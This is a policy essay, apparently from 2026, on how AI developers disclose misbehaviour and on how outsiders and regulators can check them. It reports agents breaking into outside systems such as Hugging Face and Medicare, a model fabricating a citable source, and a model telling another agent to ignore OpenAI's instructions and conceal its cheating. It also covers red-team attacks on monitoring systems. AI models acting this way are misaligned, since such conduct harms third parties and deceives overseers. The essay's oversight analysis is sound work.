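Some unexpected behaviour falls outside every legal definition of an incident but still interests researchers and the public. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

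OpenAI staff knew about the episode and decided not to disclose it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company made this decision because it did not consider the episode a security incident and because the behaviour resembled cases it had already reported. The company also acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public.

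On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process. Any employee can flag a possible case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
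| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Large investigation, including cases that may require telling third parties | No fixed date |

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the large-investigation track. That track has no deadline, so the framework sets none for the cases most likely to have victims. These cases often need more time, but OpenAI could set a separate deadline for telling the victim, even if a full public account has to wait.

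OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In one, from October 2025, a model that could not find a source uploaded a file to the internet and cited it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an April 2026 case in which agents that were supposed to use only local files shared them through a public website. In another case, an unreleased model told an agent in training to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating.

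These reports give other developers something specific to look for in their own models. As OpenAI acknowledges, they don't establish how common the behaviour is, because the company chose the cases and did not say how many runs it had examined. The reports left out the Medicare break-in, although OpenAI had emailed the agency six days earlier. The omission was defensible, since the agency had only just confirmed the flaw and a public report might have helped attackers find it.

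The voluntary framework is separate from OpenAI's procedure for legally required reports. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff assess and investigate potential incidents, and analyse whether any law requires a report or whether other outreach is advisable. When the deadline is 72 hours or five days, they have to begin the legal analysis alongside the technical investigation. The company largely decides for itself whether to tell a victim, unless another law applies.

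OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. It is also working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but did not. In the AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, for example, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer rejected the code.

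Reports of near misses are useful because serious incidents are rare. If a regulator receives four incident reports one year, a change to two or six the next could easily be due to chance. For independent events, a count of n typically varies by about √n, which is 50% of a count of four but 5% of a count of 400. Near misses are more common, so reports of them could reveal a trend much sooner, provided that companies apply the same definition and do not just become better at finding them.

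The European Commission's Code defines near misses but does not require developers to report them separately. A developer includes data on near misses only when it reports a serious incident and can reasonably connect the two. A developer that had only near misses in a year would therefore file no reports under this commitment.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would go further by requiring the organisations it covers to report incidents capable of having a significant impact as well as those that have had one. They would have to send an initial notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. Some, including data centres, would also have to tell affected customers. A law on frontier models could likewise require developers to report near misses and notify victims.

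Australia's review recommends protections for companies that report near misses. American aviation has long had a similar arrangement. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Unlike a pilot, who generally knows about a close call, an AI developer may have to search millions of records to find one.

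### Overload, unpatched flaws and liability

A broad duty to report incidents could produce more reports than a regulator can read. If a developer searched two billion runs and found an unauthorised action in one of every 100,000, it would have 20,000 cases to report. Reviewing them at two hours each would take 40,000 hours, or more than 20 full-time employees for a year, and review of the most serious cases might be delayed along with the rest.

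The regulator could avoid most of this by sorting cases by who was affected. Developers would report quickly whenever a model entered an outsider's system without permission, and send periodic totals for behaviour that stayed within their own systems. Anthropic's searches of its test runs found only four incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, so the urgent category might be small. The EU Code also lets developers combine similar incidents in one report, as long as they meet the deadline for the first. This would suit a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where hundreds of agents joined the same attack.

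Reports can also expose flaws that nobody has fixed. If OpenAI had published the details of the Medicare flaw in August, other attackers could have used it before the agency repaired the portal. Even a confidential government database of such flaws would attract hackers.

This is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the victim, who needs the technical details to repair the system. The authority usually needs fewer details at first, such as the model involved, the kind of system and whether the attack could spread. The developer and the victim can then agree on a date for a public account. According to the tabled documents, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

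Companies may also fear that a prompt report will be used as evidence against them. The EU Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop a regulator from investigating the facts in it. A 2024 Australian bill went further by limiting how agencies could use information that organisations voluntarily gave to cyber security officials. The law firm Ashurst warned that such protections would not necessarily prevent criminal investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia bolsters cyber defences with security bill*.

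An Australian parliamentary committee wants to extend these "limited use" protections to frontier AI companies. The government has agreed to explore something similar but did not mention it when announcing its planned legislation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. A company that expects its report to lead to its prosecution has a strong reason not to report an incident, particularly one that nobody else is likely to discover.

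A law could bar regulators from using a timely incident report as evidence in penalty proceedings but let them act on evidence they obtained independently. Late reports would get no protection. Developers would then have a reason to report quickly, and victims could still seek compensation. Full immunity would go too far, because a careless developer could escape responsibility by reporting the damage.

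## Checking developers' claims from outside

Developers write their own safety frameworks and incident reports, and a regulator with no other evidence can't tell how well these match what happens inside the company. In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. The company's central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also considered a true figure above two plausible.

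A factor of two matters because of Anthropic's own safety policy. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to make its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development, by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Readers of the public report could not see how close the company thought it might be to that point.

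Published plans have a similar weakness. A developer can truthfully write that it monitors its agents even if the monitor is easy to evade. In October 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A three-week exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several. A regulator could not have found these vulnerabilities by reading the companies' frameworks.

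### What an outside checker needs

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, METR described the access a thorough investigation would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

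Transcripts show what an agent did and what it wrote about its reasons. Investigators can run the model again to see whether it repeats the behaviour, and whether it does something worse when they change the instructions. The training data may show that similar behaviour earned rewards. The developer can get better evidence of a cause from an ablation test, which involves retraining a model without part of the data and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

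Interviews help investigators understand which records exist and how the developer chose which ones to share. A developer can give a misleading picture by selecting 100 transcripts out of 10,000, even if it alters none of them.

The checker also needs to be free to publish. If a company can suppress a bad result, the public may assume the checker found no problems. Freedom to publish matters less when the checker reports to a regulator with the power to act, because the regulator can read the full findings even if the public cannot.

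### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI initially gave METR and Redwood Research two days on its premises at the end of July. It invited the three investigators back twice in August, for a total of six days. A regulator would probably find the terms described in their report too narrow.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' first message boards in May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides then agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had published a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

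The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. An official who read the result would learn a great deal about how the agents organised themselves, but would still have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the repairs were adequate.

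The investigators also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from experimenting on the model. They could have run a copy on an isolated machine without restoring the researchers' access.

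OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work but could remove any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments.

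Critics argue that this was not an independent investigation. The company chose the dates, limited the questions, supplied the computing credits and could cut the text. If it disliked the result, it could decline to invite anyone after the next incident. It could still tell the public that independent experts had examined the attack. The critics mostly blame these terms rather than the researchers, who were open about them.

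Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and say this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also describe OpenAI as forthcoming, and the improvement in the data between visits is evidence that it was.

At first, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This set can't show what share of the agents joined the attack, because it leaves out many that did not. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by looking for use of the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity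 on the board.

The investigators also concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face for a different reason than the one OpenAI first gave publicly.

The heavy use of AI was harder to avoid because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 35 working years to finish. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit.

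GPT-5.6 Sol may not have analyzed the transcripts honestly, because it had taken part in the attack itself. Using a rival company's model would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI might have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided both problems, though it might have been less capable.

The critics are right that the arrangement lacked the independence a regulator should require. It still gave the public detailed evidence they would not otherwise have had, just over six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Sato, a METR staff member, had earlier defended a similar right of review over METR's evaluation of GPT-5, partly because that report was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". A regulator should likewise treat the Hugging Face investigation as useful evidence that does not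 replace an official inquiry.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A reviewer who sees only a company's written argument can find gaps in it but can't check the facts behind it. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on AI that speeds up AI research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions.

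In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

METR had much more access for the two reviews it published on 5 November. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw data on training, computing power and the company's use of AI, as well as test results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. That is roughly 138 working days, compared with at most 18 on site at OpenAI.

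| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, August–October |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Agents' behaviour in one incident | Speed of AI development |
| Models | No access to the main model | Test results for unreleased models |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board | Data on training, computing power and AI use |
| Staff interviewed | Nine researchers | About fifteen interviews |
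| Publication | Company could redact; little of importance missing, according to the investigators | Company could redact; most of the key evidence missing |

METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving by dividing the recent rate of progress by the earlier one. A result of 2 means the company now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the figure since October 2025 was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4.

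From all its evidence, METR estimated an acceleration factor of about two for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates little weight because respondents put little effort into their answers and faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

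METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

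According to Brinsa, METR used the private report's numbers to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speed-up as about two instead of below two. The difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to about 11 days of progress a year, measured at the company's old pace. None of METR's measurements was precise enough to distinguish the two values. The dispute was therefore mostly about how to describe an uncertain result near a threshold. A rule could settle this in advance by requiring the stronger safeguards once there is a substantial chance that the company has crossed the threshold.

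The public can't easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

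Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason deserves more weight than commercial sensitivity, because publishing a way to speed up AI development could increase the risk under review. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in guarding its methods. A regulator could resolve this by having a second team read the unredacted evidence in confidence.

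### Powers to demand access

All these reviews needed the company's consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI readily agreed to join the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. A company with worse results could have declined to take part.

The EU can already examine advanced AI models without an invitation from their developers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to provide documents and information. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if these are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface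 or other technical means, including source code. It can also fine a developer that refuses.

It is doubtful whether these powers cover a research model that the developer never releases, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research model.

| Law or proposal | Who would check | What they would examine |
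|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Documents and the model itself |
| Illinois act, audits from 2028 | Independent auditor, every year | Compliance with the developer's plan, and its internal controls |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Yearly auditor for large developers; licensed assessor for very large ones | Compliance; for very large developers, also whether they reduce catastrophic risk enough |
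| American AI Security Act, proposed | National Security Agency | Models, for national security risks |
| Australia's plan | Independent evaluators | Not yet defined in legislation |

Auditors can find out whether a developer has broken its safety commitments, but they cannot make up for commitments that are too weak. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to monitoring every hacking test, but staff switch the monitors off for some of them. An Illinois auditor could discover this in the company's unredacted documents and report it.

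The licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act could go further, because they would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough and would assess the company continuously. An assessor with access to OpenAI's internal alerts might have connected the message board that one team saw in May with the network alert in June. A yearly audit would probably have come too early or too late to do so.

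The National Security Agency knows more than almost any private auditor about how capable states attack computer systems. But it might classify its findings, leaving customers and other governments uninformed. The agency also collects intelligence by breaking into foreign systems, so it may want to keep secret some of a model's abilities or the software flaws it finds. A review by the agency would be better suited to national security questions than to general public oversight.

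A government's legal powers also end at its border. The UK's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced government testers, but its access to US models was interrupted in 2026. Even a willing developer may be unable to give access, for instance if its own government requires an export licence for the model. Australia would face the same difficulty in evaluating models whose weights and records are in the United States. It could make access a condition of selling in Australia, though its small market gives it less leverage than the EU has.

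### How well the comparison with air accidents works

People who want compulsory investigations often point to aviation. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board and preserve the wreckage and flight recorders. The board is a federal agency, separate from the aviation regulator, whose task is to establish the probable cause and recommend changes. It can demand evidence but does not issue fines.

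The board still relies on the companies' knowledge. The manufacturer and the airline send engineers to help gather and explain the evidence, but the board writes its own conclusions. American law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. Victims can still sue using the underlying facts.

Under this system, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have chosen the dates and questions, and ordered OpenAI to preserve the research model and its training data. OpenAI's engineers would have explained how the systems worked, much as the nine researchers did in August, but the company could not have vetoed any text.

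In aviation, the board is not allowed to release the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, but it publishes the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. The investigator therefore decides which sensitive parts of the transcript to publish, whereas METR had to leave such decisions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The international practice for investigating air crashes would have helped Australia. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that built it takes part. Under the same rule, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare break-in, with American officials and OpenAI's engineers assisting.

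The comparison with air crash investigations is weaker when it comes to evidence. Airliner crashes don't go unnoticed, but an agent can enter a government website without anyone noticing for weeks. Airliners also carry recorders built to survive a crash, whereas a developer may have deleted its records or an agent may have altered them. An investigation board for AI would therefore need rules on record-keeping before it could do much.

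Finding the cause may also be harder. If a broken bolt brought down an aircraft, investigators can tell every airline to inspect that bolt. A model's behaviour may come from a combination of training rewards, instructions and impossible tasks, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone works out which of these caused it. Air-accident investigations often take a year or more, so a board for AI would have to publish interim findings much sooner. However, the board could run a model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, which air-accident investigators can't do with a crashed aircraft.

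### Secrets, conflicts of interest and too few people

A developer has good reason to worry about showing outsiders its most valuable information, because every person with access to unreleased models or unpatched flaws is another target for thieves and spies. METR's list of announcements mentions two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

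Keeping the work on the developer's premises reduces this risk, since the data never leaves the building. But it makes the investigators depend on the company's computers and on staff who fetch the data, as at OpenAI. A good compromise would be to give investigators an isolated workspace at the company and a legal right to request complete records, with an independent official to settle disputes about redactions. The public could then read a shorter version of the investigators' report while the regulator kept the full one.

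METR does not accept payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free computing credits from them. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. The $400,000 in credits it used at OpenAI was less than 1% of that, so it could probably have paid for them itself. Its dependence on companies for access matters more than the credits, because donors cannot provide that access.

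Commercial auditors may have stronger conflicts of interest. If developers choose and pay them, an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to overlook problems. A regulator could instead assign auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and replace them every few years. But each new team would have to learn how the company's systems work.

People who can do this work are also scarce. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If every model above the American computing threshold needed as much work, the roughly 30 models expected by 2027 would require about 18 full-time specialists, and the more than 200 expected by 2030 about 120. These are small numbers for a government, but candidates need to understand both how developers train models and how attackers break into systems, and frontier companies compete to hire the same people.

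The shortage of qualified evaluators already weakens a rule in the EU's Code of Practice, which generally expects developers to bring in independent evaluators but excuses those that search early and cannot find a qualified one. The shortage also concentrates a lot of influence in a few organisations. METR has worked with five large AI companies, gives technical help to the European AI Office and is a partner of the UK institute. If its methods miss a problem, companies and regulators may miss it too.

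Until more specialists are available, regulators will have to choose where to send them. Ordinary security auditors could handle routine audits, since they can largely check whether a company keeps its records, restricts access to its model weights and isolates its tests. Specialists could then focus on models with new abilities and on serious incidents, where someone has to run the model and review what its agents did.
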